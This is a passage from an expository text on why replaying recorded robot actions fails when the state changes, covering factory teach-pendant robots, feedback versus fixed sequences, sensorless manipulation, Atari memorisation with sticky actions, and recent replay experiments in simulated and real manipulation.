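What these systems lacked was arithmetic. Consider a pallet with four rows of six parts. *Robot programming languages and systems*, a textbook chapter, points out that it is better to teach one corner and calculate the other positions than to teach them all. If c is the corner, and a and b are the steps from one row and one column to the next, the part in row i and column j is at

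The chapter's approach in symbols: c + (i − 1)a + (j − 1)b

One recorded position and two known distances replace 24 recorded positions. Engelberger and colleagues used a computer for the same purpose, but only during teaching. The computer calculated every position on the pallet and stored them in the robot's memory, so the robot still played back a fixed list.

Robots with a full programming language could do such calculations while they worked. They could touch the edges of a pallet at several points, work out where it was, and shift every pickup accordingly. But someone had to write the program. Lozano-Perez reports that most of the statements in many robot programs checked for errors, and that these languages were too difficult for the typical factory worker. Guiding needed far less expertise because it left out all these checks.

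### The MH-1 and programming by touch

The MH-1, a robot hand built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, existed at the same time as the first Unimate but was very different. It had touch sensors all over the hand, pressure sensors between the fingers and light detectors under the fingers. The TX-0 computer controlled it. Its programming language, MHI, dates from 1960–61, and Lozano-Perez calls it the first language for programming a robot at this level.

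A Unimate instruction consisted mainly of a destination, while an MHI instruction gave a direction, a speed and a condition for stopping. In one sample program, the hand moves along a line at speed 120 while the computer monitors one sensor. If the sensor reading drops by 10 from its starting value but stays above 206, the program goes to one sequence of instructions. If the reading falls to 206 or less, the hand stops and the program goes to another sequence. Otherwise, the hand keeps moving.

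For the cup, such a program could be "move forward until the fingers sense pressure, then close them". It would work whether the cup was 20 or 30 centimetres away, without any recorded distance. The cup would still have to be on the hand's path, because MHI could not do arithmetic and so could not calculate a new direction. The language made the next action depend on what the hand sensed, and many years passed before anyone produced a more general language.

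Factories nevertheless bought robots that replayed positions, probably largely because of cost. Brooks notes that computers were too expensive for commercial robots like the Unimate, so Unimation had to build an arm that worked without one. A car plant that made the same part for years could also spread the price of a feeder over a huge number of parts. Keeping the part still was therefore cheaper than giving the robot a sense of touch.

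### Replay in modern factories

Recorded positions have remained useful even though computers are no longer expensive. *Robot programming languages and systems* reports that most robots with a programming language still have a teach pendant. Programmers can write the logic as code and set individual positions by moving the arm.

Newer systems also combine recording with feedback. In 2007, ABB introduced a robot for grinding and polishing metal castings. A worker leads it by hand along a rough path, then the robot follows the surface of the part with a force sensor and records the exact path. When it grinds, it uses feedback to control the pressure and speed of the tool. Marshall and Bredin report that this cuts programming time by up to 80%, which is the manufacturer's own figure.

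Sales figures don't show how many robots still replay fixed positions, because the same arm can run either a recorded list of positions or a program that gets its targets from a camera. Brooks provides indirect evidence. He wrote in 2021 that the vast majority of industrial arms still could not measure and apply forces, which research arms at Stanford could do around 1970. Those industrial arms can't fit a part into a hole by feel, as a person does. Some of them have cameras, though, so the share that works entirely from recorded positions must be smaller than the share that can't sense force.

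## Why a fixed action sequence fails when the state changes

A fixed sequence is a policy that ignores the state. At step 40 of the cup recording, it returns "up one centimetre" whether the gripper holds the cup, holds nothing or has caught on the shelf. Since the set of all policies includes every sequence, the best policy can never do worse than the best sequence, as Atanasov points out in the lecture slides *Markov Decision Processes*. How much better it does depends on how uncertain the state is and whether the physics makes errors grow or shrink.

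### When a sequence is as good as a policy

In still air, the agent on the grid did equally well with a fixed sequence and with a policy. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Dynamic Programming* gives this as a general rule for deterministic problems, in which each state and action lead to exactly one next state, s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t). If the starting state is known, an engineer can calculate the best policy's actions in advance. The first action, a_1 = π(s_1), leads to s_2 = f(s_1, a_1), which determines a_2 = π(s_2), and so on to the end. Playing back these actions produces the same states and total reward as following the policy. Sensors would not improve the result, because the engineer could have predicted every reading.

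Atanasov uses a problem with ten states, ten actions, four steps and a known start to show how much easier it is to find an action sequence than a policy. There are 10⁴ possible sequences. A policy needs one action for the first step and one for each of the ten states at each of the three later steps, which makes 31 choices and 10³¹ possible policies. An algorithm doesn't have to try them all, because it can work backwards from the last step and deal with each state separately, but the work still grows with the number of states. *A Pontryagin Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2024) avoids this extra work by using reinforcement learning to find a single action sequence.

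### A cup on the left or the right

Now suppose the cup stands on the left or the right of the table with equal probability, and the arm has time for only one grasp. Let L be 1 if a given sequence would succeed with the cup on the left and 0 if it would fail, and let R be the same for the right. The sequence's chance of success is

½L + ½R

If an object is equally likely to be on the left or the right, a fixed sequence with one grasp succeeds at most 50% of the time, because the grasp can't be in both places. Picking a sequence at random doesn't help, because the average of their success rates is also at most 50%. A policy that uses the object's observed position to reach for the correct side succeeds every time.

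The 100% success rate assumes that the camera always identifies the correct side. If it does so with probability q, the policy succeeds with probability q, so at q = 0.5 looking doesn't help. In *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations*, Maynard-Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied how the advantage of feedback changes with the length of the task. In the textbook case, with linear dynamics, random noise and observations that are equally good whatever the robot does, the advantage grows at least in proportion to the task's length. They also analysed a simple system in which small actions give poor observations. When the observations were weak enough, no policy could beat the best fixed sequence by more than a constant amount, however long the task ran. With somewhat better observations, a controller could gain a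 lot, but only if it sometimes took an action just to improve its observations.

Taking a sensor reading may also reduce the robot's reward. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) describes a short route with an obstacle in either its left or its right passage, and a safe route with a higher penalty. For a problem with the same structure, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives rewards of 30 for choosing the open passage, 0 for the blocked one and 20 for the safe route. Always going left on the short route earns 15 on average, as does always going right, so the best fixed plan is the safe route. A policy that takes the short route and observes which passage is open earns 30 every time. That is 10 more than the best fixed plan, so if a sensor reading reduces the reward by more than 10, the robot should take the safe route without one. *Reinforcement Learning for Mixed Open-loop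 and Closed-loop Control* describes an algorithm that learns when a reading is worth the lost reward.

This example also shows a weakness in a common compromise, in which the robot picks the best fixed plan, carries out the first action, looks, and then picks a new plan. Atanasov describes this as taking less computation than finding a full policy and guaranteed to beat a plain sequence, but here it only ties with one. At the fork, both fixed plans through the short route average 15, so the robot takes the safe route for 20. It looks at every step, but it plans as if it won't be able to look again.

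The state doesn't have to be physical. In another of Atanasov's examples, a chess player has a two-game match, with sudden death if the score is level. Bold play wins 45% of games and loses the rest, while timid play draws 90% and loses the rest. The best fixed plan wins the match 43% of the time. A player who plays timidly only when ahead wins

0.45 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.45) + 0.55 × 0.45 × 0.45 ≈ 54%

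The player is the weaker of the two in every single game, and becomes the favourite just by checking the score.

### A displaced object

Real objects can be anywhere, not just in one of two places. Suppose the gripper opens to 10 centimetres and the cup is 8 centimetres wide. If the recording centred the gripper on the cup, there is a margin m of 1 centimetre on each side. If the cup's sideways position varies around the recorded one with a normal distribution and standard deviation σ, the fingers clear the cup with probability

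P(−m ≤ error ≤ m) = 2Φ(m/σ) − 1

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

| Standard deviation of the cup's position | Chance that replay clears the cup |
|---|---|
| 0.25 cm | 99.99% |
| 0.5 cm | 95% |
| 1 cm | 68% |
| 2 cm | 38% |
| 5 cm | 16% |

This is why factories spent so much on feeders and fixtures. Reducing the standard deviation from 0.5 cm to 0.25 cm cuts failures from about one in 20 to about six in 100,000.

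A policy with a camera aims at the measured position of the cup, so σ becomes the error in measuring that position instead of the error in placing the cup. A camera that locates the cup with a standard deviation of 0.25 centimetres gives the same 99.99%, even if people put the cup down five centimetres from where it should be. A good fixture and a good camera work equally well against this kind of failure, so the choice depends largely on price.

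### A failed step

Even with the cup in exactly the right place, a move can fail. A joint sticks, or the fingers slip. If a task takes 20 moves and each succeeds with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the chance that they all succeed is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

A policy that detects a failed move and repeats it needs 1/0.95 attempts per move on average, so it finishes the task in about 21 attempts. With a limit of 25 attempts, it finishes 99.9% of the time. Sticky actions, a standard technique for testing game-playing programs, cause such failures deliberately.

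These figures overstate the policy's advantage over replay for two reasons. First, one failed move doesn't always ruin a replay. An arm that misses one of its forward moves is a centimetre short and may still get its fingers around the cup. Second, the policy can't recover from some failures. If one failure in five breaks the cup, a policy that retries after every other failure succeeds only 81% of the time.

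A fixed sequence can also include retries. Suppose it performs every move twice, and repeating a move that has already worked does no harm, as with closing fingers that are already closed. Each pair of moves then fails with probability 0.05², so the whole task succeeds 95% of the time. But this takes 40 moves, while the policy takes about 21, and most moves in the cup task can't be repeated harmlessly. For example, an arm that repeated every "up one centimetre" would end up far above the shelf.

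### A small error that grows

Let e_t be the difference between the actual state and the recorded one at step t, reduced to a single number, such as millimetres off course. Let a be the factor by which the physics multiplies this difference in one step if the robot simply takes the recorded action. (In this calculation, a is a number and not an action.) Under replay,

e_{t+1} = a·e_t

so after n steps the first error has grown or shrunk by a factor of aⁿ. Here is what happens to an error of 1 millimetre:

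| | After 10 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0.8 | 0.1 mm | 0.00001 mm |
| a = 1 | 1 mm | 1 mm |
| a = 1.1 | 2.6 mm | 117 mm |

A marble in a bowl behaves like the first row because it rolls back to the bottom wherever it starts. A cup on a table behaves like the second because it stays where someone pushed it. A broom balanced on a hand behaves like the third because it falls faster the further it leans.

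With feedback, the robot corrects its action by −k·e_t, much as a servo does. The number k, like the servo's K, is called the *gain*, and b is how far one unit of action moves the state in one step. The error then follows

e_{t+1} = a·e_t − b·k·e_t = (a − bk)·e_t

With a = 1.1, b = 1 and k = 0.3, the factor is 0.8, so the falling broom's error shrinks, as the marble's does. For the same a and b, any gain k between 0.1 and 2.1 makes the error shrink. At k = 2.2 the reaction is too strong: the factor is −1.1, so the error swings from side to side and grows as fast as it does under replay. If b is zero, no gain helps, because the robot's actions don't affect the error.

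Error can build up even when a = 1, the case that looks harmless in the table, if new errors keep arriving. If a slightly miscalibrated joint adds 0.1 millimetres of error at every step, the total levels off at 0.5 millimetres when a = 0.8. After 50 steps, it reaches 5 millimetres and keeps rising when a = 1, and reaches 116 millimetres when a = 1.1.

The state of a real robot has many numbers in it, so engineers need a more general version of "a is below 1". Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, use one that compares any two runs, with states x_t and x′_t. If both runs use the same actions, the dynamics are *open-loop stable* when

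‖x_t − x′_t‖ ≤ C·ρ^{t−1}·‖x_1 − x′_1‖

Here ‖·‖ is the size of the difference, ρ is between 0 and 1, and C is at least 1. The factor ρ plays the same role as a, and C allows an error to grow for a while before it shrinks. With C = 3 and ρ = 0.9, an error of 1 millimetre could reach 2.7 millimetres at the next step, but by step 50 it must be below 0.02 millimetres. The full definition has a second term for differences between the two runs' actions, whose effects must fade at the same rate.

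Zhang and colleagues point out that a low-level position controller can make an arm open-loop stable with respect to the positions it is commanded to reach. The servo did this in early factory robots. When such a robot replays a list of positions, errors in its joint positions shrink at each step (a factor below 1), but an error in the cup's position stays the same size (a factor of 1).

Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, measured this growth factor for simulated robot arms on 12 tasks, such as opening a drawer or hanging up a tool. Starting from states in recorded demonstrations, Goyal slightly changed one action, replayed the rest of the recording and tracked the resulting error over 24 steps. The median growth factor was between 1.007 and 1.026 per step, depending on the task, and was highest for hanging the tool, which requires a precise insertion.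 Over the 24 steps, the error clearly shrank by half or more in at most 5.5% of states in any task, and clearly doubled or worse in 3% to 31%. In the remaining states, the change was smaller or too uncertain to classify.

The errors grew mostly in the first few steps and then levelled off. A constant growth factor of 1.1 over 50 steps is therefore a fair model of a falling broom but exaggerates the error growth in a typical arm. Still, the measurements give little reason to expect the physics of ordinary manipulation to correct small mistakes. Errors also seldom shrank when a learned policy could observe the state again, so feedback needs the right gain k to correct them.

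### Juggling without seeing the ball

Some robots do very well without observing the objects they handle. Schaal and Atkeson (1993), in *Open loop stable control strategies for robot juggling*, analysed ways for a robot to keep juggling a ball whose position it never measures. As with the broom, you would expect a small error in one bounce to make the next one worse.

When a ball bounces on a racket that moves up and down in a fixed rhythm, the timing of the hits can correct errors in the ball's height. This happens if the racket is still rising but already slowing down when it meets the ball. A ball that went too high comes down late, when the racket is moving more slowly, so it gets a weaker hit. A ball that didn't go high enough comes down early and gets a stronger one. For example, a ball that leaves the racket at 3.1 metres per second instead of 3 returns about 0.02 seconds late. If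 the racket is slowing at 3 metres per second squared, it is by then moving 0.06 metres per second more slowly. If the racket were speeding up, the late ball would get a stronger hit and the error would grow.

*One-handed juggling* (Schaal, Sternad and Atkeson, 1996) confirmed that stable bouncing occurs when the racket is slowing down, and found that people juggle this way too. *Bouncing a ball* (Sternad, Duarte and colleagues, 2001) found that people still do this with their eyes closed, but their bounces vary more. Sensing can therefore make the bouncing steadier even when the physics corrects errors.

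Ronsse, Lefèvre and Sepulchre (2006), in *Sensorless Stabilization of Bounce Juggling*, explain what the movement adds. On a motionless table, a perfectly elastic ball keeps bouncing to the height it started from, so a = 1. If the ball loses some energy at each bounce and the table vibrates at the right frequency, the ball settles at one particular height, so a is below 1. They extended this to a ball travelling back and forth between two tilted edges, and confirmed it with a real machine. Some patterns that are unstable between motionless edges became stable when the edges swung in a regular rhythm, but only within a limited range of swing sizes. Ronsse and colleagues call their example "somewhat extreme and contrived".

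The Blind Juggler, a later machine from Zurich, also keeps a ball bouncing without sensors despite disturbances, as Popular Science reported in *robot juggles without sensors* (2009).

### Arms that return to their path

In Schaal and Atkeson's work, "open loop" meant that the controller ignored the ball. The arm was still under position control, so it had feedback about its own joints. Plooij, Wolfslag and Wisse removed that feedback too in *Open Loop Stable Control in Repetitive Manipulation Tasks*. Their arm had two joints and a spring at the shoulder, and it moved in a horizontal plane between a pick-up point and a drop-off point. The motor currents followed a schedule that depended only on time.

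For such an arm, the factor a is replaced by a matrix that converts the errors in position and speed at the start of a cycle into the errors at the end. The matrix's eigenvalues are the factors by which it stretches certain combinations of errors. If they all have an absolute value below 1, small errors die out over many cycles. Plooij and colleagues had a computer search for the schedule that used the least current while keeping every eigenvalue below 0.9. In simulation, they started the upper arm about 4 degrees off and the lower arm about 9 degrees off, and the arm drifted back to its cycle by itself.

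The real arm also returned to a stable cycle after a disturbed start, but this cycle differed from the simulated one, probably because the arm sagged slightly under gravity. Stability doesn't correct errors in the model of the robot, so an arm that recovers from every disturbance can still miss the object every time.

In a follow-up, *Learning robustly stable open-loop motions for robotic manipulation* (2014), Wolfslag, Plooij and colleagues dealt with the two problems separately. They first looked for a path that would remain stable even if the model was somewhat wrong. Then they let the real arm repeat the motion with slow feedback, adjusted the schedule after each cycle, and disconnected the feedback once the arm followed the path. The result was accurate to 2.5 centimetres, which they consider good enough for many pick-and-place jobs, but this is too inaccurate for the cup, where the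 margin is 1 centimetre. They also needed feedback to learn the schedule. They suggest such arms for places where sensors are impractical, for example because of radiation, but sensors are practical in an ordinary kitchen.

### Orienting parts without sensors

The juggling ball and the swinging arm repeat their motion, so errors can fade over many cycles. A short sequence performed once can also remove uncertainty if it pushes objects against something solid. Erdmann and Mason (1988), in *An Exploration of Sensorless Manipulation*, dropped an object into a tray at a random angle and had a robot arm tilt the tray in a planned series of directions. The object slid into and along the walls and into corners. For some objects, a particular series of tilts always leaves the object at the same angle. LaValle (2020), in *Nonprehensile Manipulation*, gives the example of an L-shaped Allen wrench.

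A wall stops an object that arrives at one angle and turns an object that arrives at another, so it acts like an "if" statement in a computer program. Erdmann and Mason describe this as using mechanical decisions instead of sensing. Their planner used a simple model of sliding, and they report only that its programs sometimes worked.

*Squeezing parts* (LaValle, 2020) describes how a gripper can do the same by squeezing. Take a flat block of 6 by 4 centimetres, lying at an unknown angle between two flat jaws. As the jaws close slowly, they turn the block until two of its sides lie flat against them. If the long axis starts within about 34 degrees of the direction of squeezing, it ends up along that direction. Otherwise it ends up at right angles to it. The robot then opens the jaws, turns them by 45 degrees and squeezes again. The long axis is now 45 degrees from the direction of squeezing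 in either case, which is more than 34, so it always ends up at right angles. After two squeezes, the block lies at a known angle to the jaws, apart from a half-turn that makes no difference to a rectangle, and the robot hasn't had to measure anything.

LaValle reports that a sequence of this kind exists for any part with straight sides, again up to turns that look the same, and that the number of squeezes grows at most in proportion to the number of sides. The model assumes slow jaws and very little friction on one of them. *Model-free Sensorless Manipulation* found, in simulations and on real robots, that a long enough series of random actions can also bring an object to one final position under some circumstances.

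A fixed sequence can exceed the 50% limit for an object on the left or the right if the robot can tilt the surface. With a sturdy block on a walled tray instead of a cup on a table, the robot can tilt the tray to the left, wait for the block to slide to the left-hand wall, and grasp it there. This sequence succeeds from both starting positions. The proof of the limit doesn't apply because it assumed that no action before the grasp could bring the object to the same place from either start. The best policy is always at least as good as the best fixed sequence, but here they are equal.

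### The condition for replay to fail

Whether replay works depends on how much of a deviation is left when it matters. If the grasp comes after n steps and can tolerate an error of m, replay succeeds in the simple model as long as

aⁿ·|e_1| ≤ m

For the cup, m is 10 millimetres. With 50 steps and a = 1.1, the first error must be smaller than 0.09 millimetres, about the thickness of a sheet of paper. With a = 1, it can be up to 10 millimetres. With a = 0.8, the formula would allow an error of 700 metres, but the model applies only to small errors, just as a marble returns to the bottom of the bowl only if it starts inside the bowl.

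The error also takes time to shrink. With a = 0.8, a 50-millimetre error from a bump ten steps before the grasp shrinks to about 5 millimetres, and the grasp succeeds. If the bump comes five steps before the grasp, 16 millimetres remain and a finger hits the cup.

Replaying a fixed action sequence fails when a deviation affects the outcome and the system's dynamics don't bring it within the task's tolerance in time. A draught that moves the curtains behind the shelf changes the state but doesn't affect the grasp. A bump to a servo-controlled arm could affect it, but the servo usually corrects the arm's position. If someone has moved the cup ten centimetres to the left, though, the cup stays there and the replayed grasp misses it.

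## Experiments that replay recorded or memorised actions

A person can swing a pendulum upright by holding one end and moving their hand from side to side. In *Robot Learning from Demonstration*, Atkeson and Schaal (1997) demonstrated this to a humanlike robot arm. When the arm simply copied the person's hand movements, the pendulum did not reach the top.

### The pendulum swing-up

Physics explains much of the failure. For a weight on a light rod of length ℓ, held by a hand that moves only sideways, the motion follows

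ℓ·θ″ = −g·sin θ − x″·cos θ

Here θ is the pendulum's angle from hanging straight down, θ″ is its angular acceleration, x″ is the hand's acceleration and g is gravity. The hand acts on the pendulum only through the last term, and cos θ changes sign when the pendulum rises above the hand. The same hand movement can therefore speed the pendulum up early in the swing and slow it down later. A robot's grip differs from a person's, and its arm doesn't follow a path perfectly, so the pendulum's motion departs from the recording and the copied movements then come at the wrong times.

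The task also has almost no tolerance for error. If the pendulum gets 99% of the energy it needs, it stops about 11 degrees short of upright and falls back.

Atkeson and Schaal succeeded when they instead used the demonstration to derive what was in effect a reward function, which scored each attempt by how closely it followed the demonstrated swing. The robot learned a model from its own attempts to predict how the pendulum responds to the hand. A planner then used the model to find hand movements that would score well. The robot tried them, used the results to improve the model and planned again. It learned quickly, and its hand was free to move differently from the person's.

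A model can also be wrong in ways that more data won't fix, for example if its equations leave out something about the real pendulum. Atkeson and Schaal therefore added a component that adjusted the plan directly, based on how the attempts turned out.

This was one task on one robot, so we can't infer from it how often copying fails. The result suggests the demonstration was good enough, since the robot could learn the task from it once it stopped copying the hand movements directly.

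### The Brute

A program can repeat its actions exactly in a video game because it doesn't depend on a physical arm or grip. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) examines how this affects research on game-playing programs. The Arcade Learning Environment is a collection of dozens of games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s console with no source of random numbers. In the original version, each game always starts in the same state, and the same joystick moves always lead to the same result.

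Some of the researchers had written a program, the Brute, to exploit this. It stores each game as a *history*, which is the list of all actions and observations so far. The histories form a tree. The root is the start of the game, and each action leads to a new branch. When a game ends, the program works backwards from the last move and updates the value of each action along the way:

value(h, a) = r + max value(h′, b)

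In this simplified form, h is the history so far, a is the action, r is the points it earned, h′ is the longer history that results, and the maximum is over all next actions b. An action the program has never tried has a value of minus infinity, so the program never ranks it above another.

Suppose the Brute's first game goes right, right, fire and scores 10 points, and its second goes right, left, fire and scores 30. After the first "right", it now assigns a value of 10 to going right again and 30 to going left. In the next game, it will usually repeat the 30-point moves, but it will occasionally make a random move in case there is something better. The game always responds identically to the same series of moves, so one try is enough to measure their value. The program never has to recognise an enemy or locate its own ship.

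Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues reported in 2015 that the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. A program that had only memorised action sequences could therefore score higher than one that had learned to respond to the screen, and no one could tell the two apart from their scores alone.

### Sticky actions

Machado and colleagues wanted a version of the games in which memorised action sequences would fail but skilled play could still succeed, so they added *sticky actions*. At every frame, the game carries out the program's chosen action with probability 0.75 and repeats the previous action with probability 0.25.

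This is a very mild disturbance. A new action takes effect immediately three times in four, and the average delay is a third of a frame, or about 6 milliseconds at 60 frames a second. The program can also choose a different action during a delay. In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid and loses a life by jumping off. If a program releases the joystick before landing at the edge, the earlier action will very likely have stopped before it causes another jump. With a fixed random delay, the old action would continue until the delay was over.

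The researchers trained the Brute and two learning programs on five games, with and without sticky actions, for 50 million frames each. One of the learning programs was DQN, the deep Q-learning program from DeepMind. These are the average scores over the last 100 games of training:

| Game | Brute, no noise | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no noise | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
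| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

In Asterix, the Brute's score fell from nearly twice DQN's to a tenth of it. DQN's score fell 11% in that game and hardly changed in the others. The second learning program, which used hand-designed descriptions of the screen, lost at most about a fifth of its score in any game.

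Even without noise, the Brute beat DQN in only two of the five games, Asterix and Space Invaders, and was weak in the other three. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, it scored about 1 and DQN scored 32. This is probably because points come only after a complete crossing, which occasional random changes to the program's best game seldom produce. These results don't contradict the Brute's 45 wins out of 55, which came against an earlier opponent under a different evaluation protocol, but they show that memorising was never a reliable way to play every game.

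The table is also not quite a test of replaying a finished recording, because each program trained with the noise from the beginning and the Brute could adapt to it. The Brute's stored histories include observations, and the version in this experiment kept estimates of how likely each outcome was, so it could in principle have chosen different actions after an action stuck.

The Brute failed because it had to learn about each possible history separately, and there were too many. Suppose a good game involves 20 changes of action, each with a 75% chance of taking effect on time, and any late change alters the picture on the screen. The chance that all 20 take effect on time is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Even if we only distinguish between "on time" and "late", there are 2²⁰ possible histories, or about a million. If an enemy is one pixel further left than last time, the Brute is in a new branch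 with no stored values. DQN's network gives similar estimates for similar screens, so it can use what it learned from the earlier game.

In *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games*, Hausknecht and Stone (2015) compared two versions of a program that evolves neural networks to play the games. One version could memorise sequences of actions, and it did much worse when they added any of several mild kinds of noise. The other, which had trained with random disturbances, scored lower without noise but held up better with it. A designer who tested both versions only without noise would therefore choose the one that handles noise worse.

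### Varying only the start

Before sticky actions, researchers commonly discouraged memorising by varying the start of the game. The program would do nothing for a random number of frames, or begin from a position that a human player had reached. Machado and colleagues point out that methods like the Brute still perform well in such tests, because everything after the start remains deterministic. If there are 30 possible starts, a program can memorise 30 sequences and use the first picture to choose between them. In Freeway, waiting at the start has no effect.

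The same applies to a robot. Moving the cup before each attempt tests whether the robot looks for the cup when it starts, but not whether it would notice if someone moved the cup later. Testing that requires disturbing the task while it is under way.

### Replaying demonstrations in a simulator

Robot simulators can also restore a recorded scene, although less accurately than an Atari game can. In *DexArena*, Ping, Hu and colleagues (2026) used this to check the demonstrations for 30 simulated tasks. The robot has arms with five-fingered hands, each with 22 joints. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset and sensor gloves controls it, while a computer records the target angle for every joint 20 times a second.

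The team kept 4,112 successful demonstrations, restored the starting scene of each one, and replayed its actions without any corrections. Of the replays, 3,222 (78%) succeeded. The rest failed even though nobody had moved an object and every sequence had worked once from what looked like the same start.

The scenes were not quite identical because the simulator cannot restore one part of the state, its internal record of the contacts between objects. Differences from the recording appeared shortly after each replay began and could grow during contact. The person who gave the demonstration would have seen such a difference and corrected it.

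| Type of task | Replays that succeeded | Share of time the hand touches the object |
|---|---|---|
| Opening and closing | 98% | 52% |
| Twisting and screwing | 87% | 47% |
| Grasping and placing | 84% | 54% |
| Pressing | 83% | 40% |
| Scooping and pouring | 74% | 71% |
| Insertion and assembly | 65% | 68% |

Tasks with more contact tended to replay less well. Across the 30 tasks, the rank correlation between amount of contact and replay performance was −0.58, where −1 would mean that a task with more contact always replayed worse than one with less. The worst task was scooping up a tomato with a spoon and carrying it to a plate, at 38%, followed by squeezing liquid out of a pipette, at 39%.

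Contact alone doesn't explain the failures. The hand touches the object for 78% of the time when it opens a lunch box, about as much as when it scoops the tomato (81%), but 99% of the lunch-box replays worked. This is probably because the lid is hinged and can move in only one way, so a slightly misplaced finger still opens it, whereas a tomato can roll off a spoon. Opening the box is also easier because the lid only has to reach 90 degrees. A blender lid has to end up within 5 millimetres of the centre of the jug, and only 58% of those replays succeeded.

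The overall figure of 78% makes replay look slightly worse than it was on a typical task, because the tasks with the most failures also had the most recordings (311 for the tomato and 110 for opening a drawer). If each task counts equally, the average is 84%.

That is higher than the average of any policy that Ping and colleagues trained on the demonstrations. The best of the six methods they tried was GR00T, a vision-language-action model from NVIDIA, which averaged 61%. The comparison is unfair to the policies, because the simulator varied the starting positions in their tests, while each replay began from its own recorded start. But it shows how misleading a test with a restored start can be, since such a test would rank a list of joint angles as the best robot controller in the benchmark.

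### Peeling, flipping, cutting and wiping

A real robot can't restore a scene exactly, especially if the task destroys the object. *Interaction Latents as Actions for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (Zheng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) tested replay on a two-armed robot with touch sensors in its fingertips. The robot had to peel a cucumber, flip a fried egg, cut celery and wipe marks off a plate.

For the replay test, the researchers put the objects back where they had been in a successful demonstration and repeated its motor commands. They used the same egg and plate each time. They had to replace the cucumber and celery, so they chose new ones of similar shape that were at least as large as the originals. The peeler might have passed over a thinner cucumber without touching it. But if the new cucumber's surface is 2 millimetres higher than the original's, the recorded path takes the blade 2 millimetres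 deeper.

The research was mainly meant to test a new kind of policy, which predicts a compressed description of the movement and the touch that should go with it. A decoder then turns this description into motor commands. The table compares replay with two policies that learned from 150 demonstrations per task. Both had access to touch, but only one used the new method.

| | Peeling | Egg flipping | Cutting | Wiping |
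|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of one demonstration | 40% | 100% | 46% | 50% |
| Policy that predicts movement and touch | 75% | 95% | 50% | 100% |
| Policy that predicts motor commands | 50% | 85% | 16% | 65% |

Replay did much worse than the new policy on peeling and wiping. This may be because both tasks require the tool to stay in contact with a surface, but the experiment doesn't separate this from other causes, such as the shape of the cucumber. A peeling attempt also had to produce and put aside three good strips in a row. If the strips were independent, replay's 40% success rate would mean it had about a 74% chance of success on each strip, compared with about 91% for the policy.

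Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their protocols differed. They matched the objects to the demonstration for replay but used their ordinary procedure for the policies, so the comparison was not controlled. Each figure for peeling and wiping comes from only 20 attempts. On peeling, replay succeeded 8 times and the policy 15 times. Two equally good methods would differ by at least that much about one time in 20. On wiping, replay succeeded 10 times and the policy 20 times, a gap that is much harder to attribute to chance.

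Replay flipped the egg every time, which none of the policies trained only on demonstrations did. It averaged 59% over the four tasks, while the best of the six policies that didn't use the new method averaged 54%. A robot that looks at the scene can still choose bad actions, so one good recording may work better than a poor policy if the objects are back where they were during the recording.

The researchers also estimated force from how much the soft fingertips deformed, and compared it with a typical expert's. On peeling, the average force error was 1.11 for replay and 2.04 for the new policy, yet replay produced a complete set of strips about half as often. One badly placed stroke can ruin an attempt without changing the average force much.

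Even the successful policy predicted 128 commands at a time and carried out all of them before taking a new observation. At 30 commands a second, it acted for more than four seconds without new information. The experiment therefore compared observing every four seconds or so with not observing at all, and the success rates on wiping were 100% and 50% respectively.

### Replaying a person's movements on a robot hand

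If replaying a motion fails, the designer could correct the motion for the object's new position, train a policy to copy it, or let the robot find its own way to do the task. Lum, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared all three with plain replay in *Crossing the Human-Robot Embodiment Gap*. Their system, Human2Sim2Robot, starts with a single video of a person doing a task by hand, recorded with a camera that also measures depth.

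The robot had one arm and a hand with four large fingers. The seven tasks included pushing a box, tipping it up against a wall, holding a jug over a pan as if to pour, and putting a plate in a rack. The object's starting position varied, usually within a square of 4 by 4 centimetres. The four methods worked as follows:

- **Replay.** Software estimated the position of the person's hand in every frame of the video and converted it into joint angles for the robot, which then moved through them in order.
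- **Object-aware replay.** The robot first measured where the object was, and shifted and turned the whole motion to match.
- **Behavioural cloning.** The team generated 30 demonstrations by running object-aware replay with the object in different places, and trained a policy on them.
- **Reinforcement learning.** A simulated robot practised moving the object along the path it had taken in the video. The real robot then used the resulting policy without further training.

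Each method had ten attempts at each task on the real robot. Reinforcement learning did best by a wide margin. Lum and colleagues give its lead as 67% over replay, 55% over object-aware replay and 68% over behavioural cloning, apparently in percentage points. If so, correcting for the object's position added about 12 points to plain replay, and most of the gap remained. (For tasks with several stages, these rates include partial credit.)

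The shift in object-aware replay is the same idea as the reference point in a 1980s factory program. The shift was accurate enough for tipping up the box, which doesn't need much precision.

Behavioural cloning did no better than plain replay, even though its policy observed the scene through a camera throughout. The policy had learned from converted hand movements, many of which were wrong because the software can only estimate where fingers are when an object hides them. The policy's small errors also led it into situations that its 30 demonstrations didn't cover, where it made larger errors.

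These results are weaker evidence about replay in general than the size of the gap suggests. In DexArena and the peeling experiment, the robot repeated commands that had already worked on that robot. Here it replayed a motion that no robot had performed. Estimation errors and a different hand added to the usual problem of acting without looking. Replaying a recording made on the robot itself would probably have worked better.

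The successful method took only two things from the video. One was the path of the object, which became the reward. At each step, the robot earned

r = exp(−α·d)

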